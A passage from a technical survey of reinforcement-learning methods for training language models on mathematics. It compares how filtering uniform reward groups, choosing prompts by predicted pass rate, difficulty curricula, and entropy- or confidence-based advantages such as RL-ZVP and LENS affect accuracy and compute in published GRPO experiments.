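Liu also found that a hand-tuned learning-rate schedule couldn't reproduce the gain. Liu attributes the remainder to a curriculum effect, in which training shifts toward more useful prompts. The neutrality proof implies little such shift within a single update, so less noisy updates or chance seem more likely explanations. Liu lists repeating the experiment with several random seeds as a next step and names the loss of variety among the model's answers as the main open problem.

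### Dropping groups without refilling the batch

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested two filters in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Zero-variance filtering leaves uniform groups out of the loss. No-Positive-Resampling permanently removes any prompt once its recorded pass rate reaches 0.9. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems and held out 1,000 of the problems to measure accuracy. Each batch had 48 prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt.

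To compare training methods, they fitted a curve to accuracy R as a function of compute C:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the starting accuracy and A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply accuracy rises. A method can therefore raise the ceiling, speed up the approach to it, or do both.

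The zero-variance filter does not refill the batch, so its only effect is to make the gradient step larger. DAPO's filter does this too, but it also puts more groups with both correct and incorrect answers into the batch.

In runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, each filter had a higher fitted accuracy ceiling than its baseline. These ceilings are extrapolations from short runs. Accuracy was measured every 100 steps and the fits usually excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours, so a run of this length provides only about 17 points. The baseline also tended to become unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

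Khatri and colleagues then combined their preferred choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 16,000 GPU-hours, along with versions that each undid one choice. The full recipe had a fitted ceiling of 0.610. Without zero-variance filtering, the ceiling was within 0.02 of that, their estimated margin of error from three runs of the full recipe. The longer runs therefore did not confirm the effect that the filter appeared to have on the ceiling in the shorter runs.

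To compare efficiency, Khatri and colleagues refitted all the curves with the same ceiling. ScaleRL had the steepest slope (B = 2.01), so the version without the filter was less efficient by this measure. For comparison, replacing ScaleRL's loss function with DAPO's lowered B to 1.77. They say the margin of error for B is difficult to estimate, so a small difference in slope is weak evidence.

A modest gain in efficiency with no change in the ceiling is roughly what one would expect mathematically from a filter that only lengthens the step. ScaleRL may need the longer step less than ordinary GRPO does, because it divides advantages by their standard deviation across the whole batch. If uniform groups stay in the batch, their zero advantages lower that standard deviation, which enlarges the other advantages and restores part of the lost step length.

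The evidence for permanently removing prompts at a pass rate of 0.9 comes from the shorter runs, since the reported 16,000-hour comparisons do not include a version without this rule. The rule also removes useful prompts, because about 81% of groups of 16 are still mixed at a pass rate of exactly 0.9. But each removed prompt makes room in later batches for one the model has not mastered, so the batch holds more mixed groups without extra sampling. The drawback is that the model no longer trains on the removed prompts, even if it starts to fail them. Khatri and colleagues justify the rule by observing that prompts that become easy typically stay easy.

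They did not test dynamic sampling itself. In their system each generator had a fixed share of the prompts, so a generator with many uniform groups would have kept the others waiting while it sampled replacements. When they reproduced DAPO for comparison, they sampled 80 prompts per batch instead of 48 and dropped the uniform groups. More than 768 of the 1,280 rollouts remained, so over 60% of the groups were mixed. They think refilling has a similar effect to using a larger batch.

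If that is right, the ScaleRL experiments on batch size give some idea of what refilling does. Increasing the batch size from 768 to 2,048 raised the fitted ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645 but delayed the halfway point from about 2,500 to about 10,900 GPU-hours. Refilling might likewise slow progress per hour early in training but improve the final result of a long run. Its effect should usually be smaller, because most refilling would increase the batch size by less.

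### Regularization on easy and hard problems

Filtering stops being neutral when the loss contains terms that act in uniform groups. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IsoCompute Playbook* by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on batches of 256 prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt. In some versions they included a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, and they tried applying the filter to these terms as well as to the ordinary loss.

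The experiments used two training sets from one mathematics dataset, selected by how often the starting model solved each problem in 16 attempts. The easy set contained problems it solved 30% to 60% of the time, and the hard set contained problems it solved at most once.

On the easy set, the regularization terms worked best without the filter. On the hard set, they destabilized training. The model's token choices became more random and its answers grew very long. Filtering the terms reduced the problem but did not prevent it, and removing them altogether gave more stable training and higher reward. For their main experiments, Cheng and colleagues therefore kept both terms on easy problems, dropped both on hard ones and left the filter off throughout.

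The frequency of uniform groups explains much of this pattern. When a problem has a pass rate of 0.03, a group of 16 answers is uniform about 61% of the time. In those groups, no reward signal opposes the entropy bonus's push toward randomness, so filtering them out should help. But the bonus still acts in the remaining mixed groups, and Cheng and colleagues found that the instability persisted when rare correct answers appeared.

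On the easy set, fewer than 1% of groups are uniform at the start. All-correct groups become common later, as the model learns to solve the problems, which is also when its answers risk becoming too similar. Leaving the entropy bonus active in those groups would help keep the answers varied, which may be why the filter lowered performance. The experiment is therefore evidence about where regularization should act, but it does not show that dropping uniform groups harms training when the loss has no regularization terms.

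### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Model and training data | Group size | Baseline | Batch refilled? | Result with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B, competition mathematics | 16 | Group mean | Yes | 50 against 42 on AIME 2024 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, mathematics | 4 | None | No refilling described | Average accuracy 2.5 and 4.3 points higher |
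| Lian | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 8 | Group mean | Yes, while prompts last | Lower accuracy after step 75 |
| Liu | Countdown | 4 | Mean of the other rollouts | Not stated | Modest gain in single-answer accuracy |
| Khatri and colleagues | 8B model, mathematics | 16 | Group mean | No | Same ceiling, somewhat more efficient |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, easy and hard mathematics | 16 | Group mean | No refilling described | Worse than unfiltered regularization on easy problems, more stable on hard ones |

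Xiong and colleagues measured their gain against a baseline that includes updates the other methods never make. Filtering removed those updates, so the gain does not predict a similar one for GRPO. It does show that uniform groups can do harm when a training method updates the model on them.

Prompt difficulty determines how many groups are uniform and whether they are all correct or all wrong. Only the number of uniform groups matters for the reward term in GRPO. Under Reinforce, all-wrong groups caused most of the harm to training. With an entropy bonus, all-wrong groups on hard problems are a source of instability, but the bonus may be most useful for all-correct groups on easy problems.

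The results of Yu and colleagues and of Lian are the hardest to reconcile, because both used DAPO's filter with a group baseline. Their models differed about twentyfold in size, and competition mathematics leaves more room for improvement than Countdown. A larger effective batch and longer steps could plausibly help in Yu and colleagues' setting and cause overtraining in Lian's. Neither comparison included repeated runs, so chance could also explain a good part of the disagreement.

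The same training curves can make a filter look better or worse depending on whether training is measured in updates, rollouts or time. A filter with refilling might reduce the number of steps by 30%, but if it discards half the groups, the whole run uses 40% more rollouts. With Lian's figure of 25% extra time per step, the same reduction would save about an eighth of the training time. Zero-variance filtering without refilling adds no rollouts, so any gain per update is also a gain per rollout.

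An experiment could separate these explanations by comparing two versions that use the same number of rollouts, one that refills its batches with mixed groups and one that uses a larger unfiltered batch. Both would have a tuned learning rate and several random seeds. If they performed equally well, DAPO's gain would come from batch size and step length, as the mathematics suggests. A consistent advantage for the refilled version would point to an effect that the analysis of single updates leaves out.

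## Training experiments on choosing prompts by pass rate

Training on prompts that the model solves about half the time often speeds up learning, but no single target pass rate has worked best for every model. In the most careful experiments, targeting a pass rate of one half helped mainly when the model failed most of the available prompts, and the benefit shrank as training went on. More mixed groups did not reliably increase learning.

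### The argument for a pass rate of one half

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, give a theoretical argument for prompts of intermediate difficulty. They consider training with a KL penalty of strength β, which keeps the model near its starting point. The best possible model under that penalty favors correct answers over incorrect ones by an extra factor of e^(1/β). The further this ideal model is from the starting model on a prompt, they reason, the more the prompt has to teach. For right-or-wrong rewards the distance, measured as a KL divergence, is

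$$D(p) = \log\big(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}\big) - \frac{p}{\beta}$$

The distance is zero when the pass rate p is 0 or 1. Bae and colleagues state that it is always at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), a bound that is largest when p = 1/2.

That bound is really an approximation for strong penalties. With β = 1 and p = 0.5, the distance is 0.120, slightly below the claimed minimum of 0.125. With weaker penalties the peak itself moves, because D(p) is largest at

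$$p = \beta - \frac{1}{e^{1/\beta} - 1}$$

This is 0.42 for β = 1 but 0.10 for β = 0.1, so the exact formula favors hard prompts when the penalty is weak. The distance also doesn't show how quickly training can cover it. The distance is large for a prompt the model solves 2% of the time, but most groups from that prompt give no training signal. The case for one half therefore rests mostly on experiments.

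### Comparing pass-rate bands

Bae and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on worked solutions, then trained it with GRPO. Each update used 16 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt, and the system refilled the batch whenever the filter dropped a group. They repeated part of the comparison on a 7B model. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Sampled pass rates kept | Correct rollouts out of 16 | 3B model | 7B model |
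|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 to 16 | 26.3% | 39.6% |
| Between 0 and 1 | 1 to 15 | 27.3% | 39.9% |
| Between 0.1 and 0.9 | 2 to 14 | 28.4% | |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | 4 to 12 | 29.8% | |
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | 5 to 11 | 30.1% | 41.8% |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 7 to 9 | 29.9% | |

Dropping only uniform groups helped a little, and keeping only prompts with pass rates from 0.3 to 0.7 helped more on both models. Unlike dropping uniform groups, restricting training to a band of pass rates changes the objective, so it can do more than reduce noise.

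The steady rise down the 3B column is somewhat uncertain, partly because one of the benchmarks is a 30-problem competition on which the 3B models solved between zero and four problems. A single problem there moves the average by 0.7 points. Without that benchmark, the band from 0.3 to 0.7 still leads the unfiltered run by 35.9% to 32.1%, but the band from 0.1 to 0.9 scores only 32.2%. The second row also reports an average of 27.3%, although its five scores average 28.1%.

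Bae and colleagues also tried six one-sided filters, and all did worse than no filter. Dropping only all-wrong groups gave 24.9%, and dropping only all-correct groups gave 24.2%. It's hard to see why removing either kind would hurt if removing both helps. This pattern probably reflects run-to-run variation of a point or two, which is as large as the differences between neighboring bands. The reward included terms for format and language, so uniform groups may have carried some signal, but that wouldn't explain why removing both kinds helps.

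A narrow band also requires many extra rollouts. If a model solves a prompt half the time, 16 rollouts contain seven to nine correct answers only 55% of the time, so a band from 0.4 to 0.6 discards nearly half the groups from an ideal prompt. With this band, the model passed the unfiltered run's best validation score in less than half as many updates, but filling the batches took so many rollouts that training took longer overall.

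Screening prompts before training took less compute, but the best pre-screened run, with a band from 0.2 to 0.8, reached only 28.4%, compared with 29.8% for filtering during training. Applying a band during training also creates a curriculum automatically. The current model's pass rate on the selected prompts stayed at about one half, while the starting model's pass rate on later batches kept falling.

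### Ranking prompts by learnability

*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) ranks prompts by learnability instead of setting cutoffs. The paper defines learnability as p(1 − p), the variance of a right-or-wrong reward when the pass rate is p.

1. Draw four times as many candidate questions as the batch needs.
2. Sample eight answers to each candidate and compute its sampled pass rate.
3. Rank the candidates by learnability and keep the top quarter.
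4. Train on the questions that remain.

They added this procedure to GRPO, PPO and VinePPO, a version of PPO that replaces the value model with extra sampled completions of partial answers. The speed-up in the table is the reduction in training steps needed to match the ordinary run's best accuracy.

| Method | Training data | Test accuracy without ranking | With ranking | Speed-up in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
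| PPO | MATH, competition problems | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO | GSM8K, grade-school problems | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO | MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO | ORZ57K, mixed mathematics | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

The ranking improved accuracy in every row, but the savings depend on whether one counts steps, rollouts or time. In the PPO and GRPO runs, it quadrupled the number of sampled answers per step. GRPO therefore needed about 2.7 times as many rollouts to match its ordinary run, although it took fewer steps. In PPO, sampling was a small part of the time, and a step went from 220 to 280 seconds, so on MATH the ranking still roughly halved the time to the same accuracy. VinePPO already samples hundreds of answers per question, and screening added only 50 seconds to a 2,000-second step.

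Foster and colleagues also prove that learnability sets an upper bound on how much one update can improve the model, under assumptions about how token gradients and advantages vary together. Training on a prompt with high learnability may still improve the model only slightly. The proof covers methods that subtract a baseline without dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which removes the dependence on learnability. GRPO had the smallest gain in the table, but that experiment also used different data and a different model.

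Suitable questions become scarce as the model improves. On GSM8K, the model trained with VinePPO approached 95% accuracy on the training questions, so Foster and colleagues had to double the candidate pool to eight times the batch size.

### Predicting pass rates before sampling

GRESO, Zheng and colleagues' rule for skipping prompts, uses only a prompt's latest run of consecutive groups with identical rewards, and it retries skipped prompts at random. A forecast can do better if it accounts for how much the model has improved since it last attempted the prompt.

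Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026) make such forecasts in *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling* with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of a changing state that can be observed only through noisy signs. Here the state is how far the language model has got with a prompt, and the signs are the results of earlier groups.

A simple version of the model has three states: unsolved, partly solved and solved. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that after an all-wrong group, the chances of these states are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

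1. **Forecast the next state.** Suppose an unsolved prompt becomes partly solved 10% of the time between visits. A partly solved prompt becomes solved 10% of the time and slips back 5% of the time. The chance that this prompt is partly solved rises to 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.325.
2. **Choose prompts.** The system compares this chance across prompts and samples answers where it is high.
3. **Learn from the result.** Suppose the system samples this prompt and gets another all-wrong group, which a partly solved prompt produces 30% of the time. Bayes' rule lowers the chance to 0.13.
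4. **Update skipped prompts too.** If the system skips the prompt, it repeats the forecast, and the chance rises to 0.34.

A prompt that was too hard can thus return because the model has probably improved, even though nobody has sampled it since.

Another approach predicts success from the prompt's text. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a simple regression to predict a prompt's pass rate from the internal activations of the model being trained, read at the end of the prompt. They refit the regression at every step on recent groups. For each update, they score 24 candidate prompts, keep the six with predicted pass rates nearest one half, and add two others at random. Scoring generates no text, but the filter added 9% to 14% to training time in the runs where it helped.

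*Goldilocks RL* (2026) points out that a predicted pass rate of one half does not guarantee mixed groups, because the predictor may be unable to tell very easy questions from very hard ones. If questions with pass rates of 0.02 and 0.98 are equally common and the predictor cannot distinguish them, it will correctly predict an average of 0.5, but only 15% of their groups of eight will be mixed. *Goldilocks RL* therefore trains its selector to predict how much the rewards in a group vary, because the update depends on that variation.

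Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, use a trial run to predict which prompts will be useful for training. They train briefly on 512 prompts, measure every prompt's pass rate before and after, and favor prompts that move out of the all-wrong range without becoming always solved. On Qwen3-1.7B they report 39.5% accuracy in mathematics, against 37.7% with uniform sampling. The comparison does not adjust for the compute used by the trial, which generated 14.7% as many rollouts as the main run.

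Their figures for dynamic sampling are also inconsistent. Their version redraws a uniform group up to four times, then drops the prompt. They report generating 1.48 times as many groups as ordinary training, or about 95 for a batch of 64 prompts, and 47.1% of these were mixed. That is 45 mixed groups, at most one per prompt. At least 19 prompts therefore never produced a mixed group, and each must have used five groups, the first plus four redraws. The total should then be at least 140 groups, not 95. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the reported gains are weak evidence that a trial run is worth doing.

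### Equal compute and the share of mixed groups

In most of these comparisons, the filtered run gets more rollouts, more time or both, but Singh and colleagues gave every method the same number of generated tokens, including the tokens in discarded groups. They trained small models on competition mathematics, with eight prompts and eight rollouts per update, and repeated their main comparisons with dozens of random seeds.

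Under this rule, dynamic sampling ended 1.8 points below ordinary GRPO (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 2.7) across 12 pairs of runs on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The discarded groups used up part of the budget, so the filtered runs made fewer updates. Adam also cancels much of the extra step length from filtering, so at a fixed learning rate the filtered model's weights may have changed less per token. A higher learning rate for the filtered runs might have narrowed the gap.

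Choosing prompts by predicted pass rate did better, raising accuracy by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B over 54 seeds (1.2 to 2.1) and by 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B over 60 seeds (0.4 to 1.1). At equal training time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. The filter also gained about a point on 1,543 further test problems that Singh and colleagues had never used for evaluation, so the result isn't limited to one small test set. On the same broad pool of problems, the other four models showed no significant gain.

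A filter that uses less compute, similar to GRESO, relies on each prompt's most recent group. It gained 0.6 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The regression did better early in training, when this filter had no history for most prompts. By the end, their difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

The models with the largest increase in mixed groups did not gain the most accuracy, which suggests that the filter does not work by supplying more mixed groups. The filter raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting that used the standard learning rate, but accuracy rose in only some of them. Changing the target pass rate on Qwen3-0.6B gives more direct evidence for the same conclusion.

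| How the system chose prompts | Final accuracy | Mixed groups | All-wrong groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order, with no choice | 44.0% | 50.0% | 35.9% |
| At random from the candidates | 44.7% | 50.3% | 35.3% |
| Predicted pass rate nearest 0.5 | 46.4% | 61.2% | 23.5% |
| Predicted pass rate nearest 0.7 | 46.6% | 56.6% | 16.7% |
| Predicted pass rate nearest 0.85 | 46.4% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The row for 0.7 comes from six seeds and the others from 18. A target of 0.85 gave almost as many mixed groups as random choice but 1.6 points more accuracy (0.9 to 2.4). Faster progress through the dataset cannot explain the gain over random choice, because random choice and the filters all move through the dataset three times as fast as ordinary training.

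Having fewer all-wrong groups doesn't hold up as the explanation on other models. On Qwen3-1.7B, a target of 0.85 cut their share from 25% to 10% with no gain in accuracy.

Singh and colleagues propose that the filter helps when the candidates' average predicted pass rate is below one half. Choosing prompts near one half then makes training easier, whereas it makes training harder when the average is above one half. The filter gave a significant gain in four of the five settings with an average below one half, and in none of the seven above it.

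They formed this idea after seeing the first results, then made six predictions in advance, five of which were correct. The incorrect one was for Llama-3.2-1B, where they expected a gain but found no statistically significant one. Four of the five correct predictions were of no gain, which was the common outcome anyway. The best evidence comes from two tests that lowered the target from 0.5 to 0.25 while keeping the model and the problems fixed. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 1.0 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which eliminated the filter's gain on both.

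Filtering mostly made the models improve faster. On both models, the filtered run reached ordinary GRPO's final accuracy with 78% of the tokens. When Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B for twice as long, the filtered run's lead fell from 1.9 points to 0.5, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Doubling ordinary GRPO's learning rate on that model also closed the gap. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, doubling the learning rate hurt both methods, but a rate that started high and fell to zero brought ordinary GRPO within half a point of the filtered run. Some published gains from filtering may therefore reflect a learning rate that was too low for the unfiltered run.

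### Raising the difficulty during training

A fixed target pass rate keeps prompts equally hard for the current model. A curriculum can also change the target, for example by starting with prompts the model usually solves and moving to ones it usually fails. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, using five overlapping pass-rate bands and groups of eight responses.

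| Stage | Correct rollouts out of 8 | Pass-rate band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 7 | 0.625 to 0.875 |
| 2 | 4 to 6 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| 4 | 2 to 4 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 to 3 | 0.125 to 0.375 |

Li and colleagues moved the model to the next stage when its accuracy on a separate set of problems stopped improving, and continued from the best checkpoint of the previous stage. For comparison, they trained another model on the stage 3 band throughout. They also tested a fixed curriculum that sorted all the problems from easy to hard once, using the starting model's pass rates.

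| Training | Average test accuracy over three seeds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, best checkpoint | 64.4% |
| Stage 3 band throughout, best checkpoint | 64.5% |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order, best checkpoint | 65.2% |
| Rising bands, end of stage 4 | 65.9% |
| Rising bands, after 100 updates in stage 5 | 64.1% |

Training at medium difficulty throughout gave no benefit over ordinary GRPO, but the rising curriculum beat it by 1.0 to 2.1 points in all three seeds. Li and colleagues used the test set to pick the comparison runs' best checkpoints, which favors those runs, so checkpoint selection does not explain the curriculum's lead.

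The harder band may not have caused the gain. By stage 4 the model had also trained on easy problems and restarted several times from its best checkpoint, while the medium-band model had done neither. A run that used the stage 4 band from the beginning would separate these effects. The cause of the decline in stage 5 is also unclear, because the model might have declined even if it had stayed in stage 4 for another 100 updates, and no run tested this. The differences are small too, since 1.4 points on GSM8K is about 19 of its 1,319 test problems.

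Li and colleagues also tracked how difficulty changed in an ordinary GRPO run. Only 21% of the problems that began in the medium band were in it at the end, although the overall ranking from easy to hard stayed fairly stable. Some of this turnover is measurement noise, because the band is only 0.25 wide and a pass rate estimated from 32 rollouts has a standard error of about 0.09 near one half. The fixed easy-to-hard order did well despite its outdated estimates, so a rough ranking may be enough for a curriculum.

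### Rare correct answers on mostly solved prompts

*F-GRPO* (2026) gives less weight to prompts the model mostly solves, because training on them can make the model lose unusual ways of reaching the right answer. This reason is unrelated to the number of mixed groups.

A model with three possible answers to a prompt shows how this happens. It gives a common correct answer 88% of the time, a rare correct answer 2% of the time and a wrong answer 10% of the time. The chance that a group of eight is mixed but doesn't include the rare answer is

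$$0.98^8 - 0.88^8 - 0.10^8 \approx 0.49$$

In such a group, the update raises the common answer's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) by some small amount c and lowers the wrong answer's score by the same amount. The rare answer's score stays put. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the rare answer's probability changes by a factor of about

$$1 - c\,(0.88 - 0.10) = 1 - 0.78c$$

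The rare answer therefore becomes less likely even though it is correct and the prompt's pass rate is rising. In this example, the rare answer also becomes less likely on average over all groups, including those that contain it.

If the common correct answer has a probability of 0.10 and the wrong one 0.88, the rare answer becomes more likely instead of less likely. The rare answer therefore loses probability on mostly solved prompts, which *F-GRPO* gives less weight. Dynamic sampling does not prevent this loss, because it keeps a group with seven correct rollouts at full weight. A pass-rate band with an upper limit would partly prevent it.

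Single-answer accuracy can hide this loss because it measures only how often one attempt succeeds. A better test is to sample many answers per problem and check whether at least one is correct. When Singh and colleagues did this with eight answers, choosing prompts with pass rates near one half raised the share of problems solved at least once by 0.9 points (0.2 to 1.7) on Qwen3-0.6B. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the filter's advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew. Eight attempts would usually miss an answer that appears 2% of the time, so these results provide little evidence about the rarest solutions.

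### Whether one target pass rate is best

The experiments don't establish a single best target pass rate. On Qwen3-0.6B, targets of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.85 gave nearly the same accuracy. In the 3B experiments by Bae and colleagues, training on the three narrowest bands gave final scores within 0.3 points of one another. A target of 0.25 removed the benefit on both models that Singh and colleagues tested it on, but Li and colleagues got their best results with a band from 0.25 to 0.5, after the model had trained on easier problems.

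The difficulty of the whole training pool seems to matter more than the exact target pass rate. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solved about 66% of the tracked training problems at the start of the GSM8K experiment. Choosing prompts with pass rates near one half did not help, as expected under Singh and colleagues' rule. One exception to the rule is VinePPO, which gained 2.7 points on GSM8K from learnability ranking even though it could solve most of the training questions. That comparison used a different training method and did not equalize the number of rollouts.

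For a model that fails most of its prompts, a target pass rate from 0.5 to 0.85 is reasonable, and predicting pass rates before sampling reduces the compute needed to reach it. For a model that already solves most of its prompts, there is little evidence that aiming for 0.5 helps at equal compute. The best target may also depend on the length of training, since most of the measured advantage came early, and on whether the developer has tuned the learning rate. All of these experiments used models of at most seven billion parameters, and nearly all used mathematics, so it is unclear what works for much larger models or longer training.

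## Training experiments that learn from uniform groups

A training system can try to learn from uniform groups instead of discarding them. Some methods reward or penalize every answer in such a group. Others bring in an answer, or a whole group, from elsewhere so that right and wrong answers can be compared. Both approaches have outperformed GRPO with the same number of rollouts. The clearest gains came from replaying recent mixed groups, which learns nothing from the uniform groups themselves.

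### The case for keeping uniform groups

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, argue that models can learn from uniform groups, because a correct answer deserves a reward and a wrong one a penalty, whatever the rest of the group did. Discarding a uniform group also wastes the time spent generating it, and generation took about half of each training step in their preliminary experiments. Between 30% and 99% of the groups in their batches were uniform. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, found that all-wrong groups alone made up nearly 45% of groups of 16 early in one run and about 35% at the end.

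An all-wrong group carries some signal, as it does under plain Reinforce, because making its answers less likely raises the pass rate on average. Making the answers in an all-correct group more likely does the same. If every rollout gets an advantage of +c in an all-correct group and −c in an all-wrong one, the expected update gains

$$c\,\big[\,p^{\,G-1} + (1-p)^{G-1}\big]\,\nabla p$$

This follows from the average score vectors derived earlier. Uniform groups push the policy in the right direction, but weakly. At a pass rate of 0.1 with groups of eight and c = 1, they add 0.48 ∇p to the 2.33 ∇p from mixed groups. If all score vectors vary by similar amounts, each uniform group also adds as much noise as a mixed one, and even the best choice of c improves the signal-to-noise ratio by less than 3% at any pass rate.

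A prompt that the model truly always or never solves provides no learning signal from the reward on average, because its pass rate has no gradient. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes 190 problems, each of which a small mathematics model solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. Under unmodified GRPO, the KL penalty dominated the updates on these problems.

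### RL-ZVP and token entropy

Le and colleagues' method, RL-ZVP (reinforcement learning with zero-variance prompts), leaves mixed groups as they are in GRPO. In a uniform group, it gives token t of rollout i the advantage

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} \alpha H_{i,t} & \text{all correct} \\ -\alpha\,\big(\max_k H_{i,k} - H_{i,t}\big) & \text{all wrong} \end{cases}$$

H is the entropy of the model's prediction at that token. It is near zero when the model is almost certain what comes next and high when many tokens are plausible. The main runs used α = 0.1, so in an all-correct group, a token with an entropy of 2 gets +0.2 and one with an entropy of 0.1 gets +0.01. In a wrong answer whose highest entropy is 2, tokens with those entropies get 0 and −0.19.

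High-entropy tokens tend to occur where the reasoning could branch. RL-ZVP reinforces these tokens after a success and avoids penalizing them after a failure, so that the model can still explore from them.

RL-ZVP rewards whatever the model did in an all-correct group, most strongly where entropy was high and the model could easily have done something else. Entropy measures how uncertain the model was at a point in its answer, not whether it chose well there, so weighting by entropy does not restore a comparison between better and worse behavior.

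Le and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 competition problems and Qwen3-8B-Base on *DAPO*'s harder dataset. They ran each filter twice, once with roughly as many rollouts as RL-ZVP and once with the same number of updates. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Rollouts, 1.7B | Updates, 1.7B | Accuracy, 1.7B | Rollouts, 8B | Updates, 8B | Accuracy, 8B |
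|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 172,000 | 672 | 31.1% | 541,000 | 1,056 | 49.9% |
| Dynamic sampling, limited rollouts | 172,000 | 320 | 30.6% | 827,000 | 32 | 35.1% |
| GRESO, limited rollouts | 174,000 | 320 | 29.6% | 815,000 | 32 | 35.9% |
| Dynamic sampling, equal updates | 422,000 | 672 | 32.9% | 2,859,000 | 1,056 | 49.6% |
| GRESO, equal updates | 272,000 | 672 | 32.4% | 2,159,000 | 1,056 | 49.0% |
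| RL-ZVP | 172,000 | 672 | 33.9% | 541,000 | 1,056 | 55.1% |

RL-ZVP's largest accuracy gain over GRPO was 8.61 points, for the 8B model on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. It also beat both filters on average, even when they used several times as many rollouts.

The limited-rollout comparison at 8B is not very informative. The model initially solved only about 2% of the problems in a batch, so dynamic sampling generated about 50 groups for each one it kept and used up its rollouts after two batches. If the longer filtered run began the same way, it needed only about four groups per kept group from then on, which means the shorter run stopped just as filtering began to require far fewer rollouts.

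GRPO also performed poorly on this dataset, where its accuracy fell sharply in the first 200 updates before recovering. Each update used 32 prompts, so if 2% of groups were mixed, about half of the early updates contained no mixed group. On an easier dataset, where about 30% of groups were uniform at the start, RL-ZVP's average gain at 8B was 3.2 points instead of 5.1, and its gain on OlympiadBench was 1.2 points instead of 8.61. Some of RL-ZVP's larger gain on the harder dataset therefore comes from GRPO's poor performance when almost every group is uniform.

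Token weighting mattered in tests on the smaller model. Full RL-ZVP averaged 49.9% on three benchmarks, against 46.8% for GRPO. Replacing the entropy formula with a plain +1 or −1 gave 46.9%, so rewarding or penalizing all tokens equally added almost nothing. Penalizing high-entropy tokens in wrong answers most, rather than least, gave 46.6%.

The results also depended heavily on α. Halving it to 0.05 removed the gain, and raising it to 0.3 put accuracy a point below GRPO's. Yet accuracy was a point above GRPO's at 0.001, a value that should barely affect training. Differences of about a point may therefore be chance, and so may part of the gain at the best setting.

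*Beyond Entropy* (2026) tests training only on rollouts from uniform groups. It replaces entropy with a contrastive measure intended to track whether each token is correct, and the resulting models scored 3.2 points higher on average than those trained with RL-ZVP. If the measure works as intended, it provides some of the comparison that uniform groups lack, but between better and worse steps instead of whole answers.

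### Comparing wrong answers by confidence

The method in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, LENS, compares the wrong answers in a group with one another. It penalizes a wrong answer more heavily when the model was more confident in it. Confidence here is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, π̄. In an all-wrong group, the reward is

$$\tilde r_i = -\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\bar\pi_i}{2\,\bar\pi_{\max} - \bar\pi_i}$$

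In a group of 16, if the most confident answer has π̄ = 0.9 and another has 0.6, their rewards are −0.063 and −0.031. LENS then subtracts the group's mean reward, so the less confident wrong answers get positive advantages and become more likely. This makes it possible to compare the answers again, but by confidence instead of correctness. It can help when the right answer is among approaches the model seldom tries.

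Feng and colleagues gave LENS and GRPO the same 16 rollouts per question and averaged two training runs of each. Accuracy rose from 54.1% to 56.6% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 67.1% to 68.6% on Qwen-2.5-3B. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose by 2.6 and 1.8 points, which fits the idea that LENS encourages exploration.

LENS changes the penalties in mixed groups too, but Feng and colleagues report strong improvements from the all-wrong groups alone. These improvements are surprising because they multiply the contribution of all-wrong groups by 0.25. After this scaling, no answer in those groups can have an effective advantage larger than about 0.016, while the smallest advantage in an ordinary mixed group of 16 answers is about 0.26.

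### Comparing with a prompt's own history

Past results on a prompt can also supply the missing comparison. Xu and Ding use them in Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO), which samples one rollout per prompt and subtracts a running estimate of that prompt's pass rate, v̂:

$$A = R - \hat v$$

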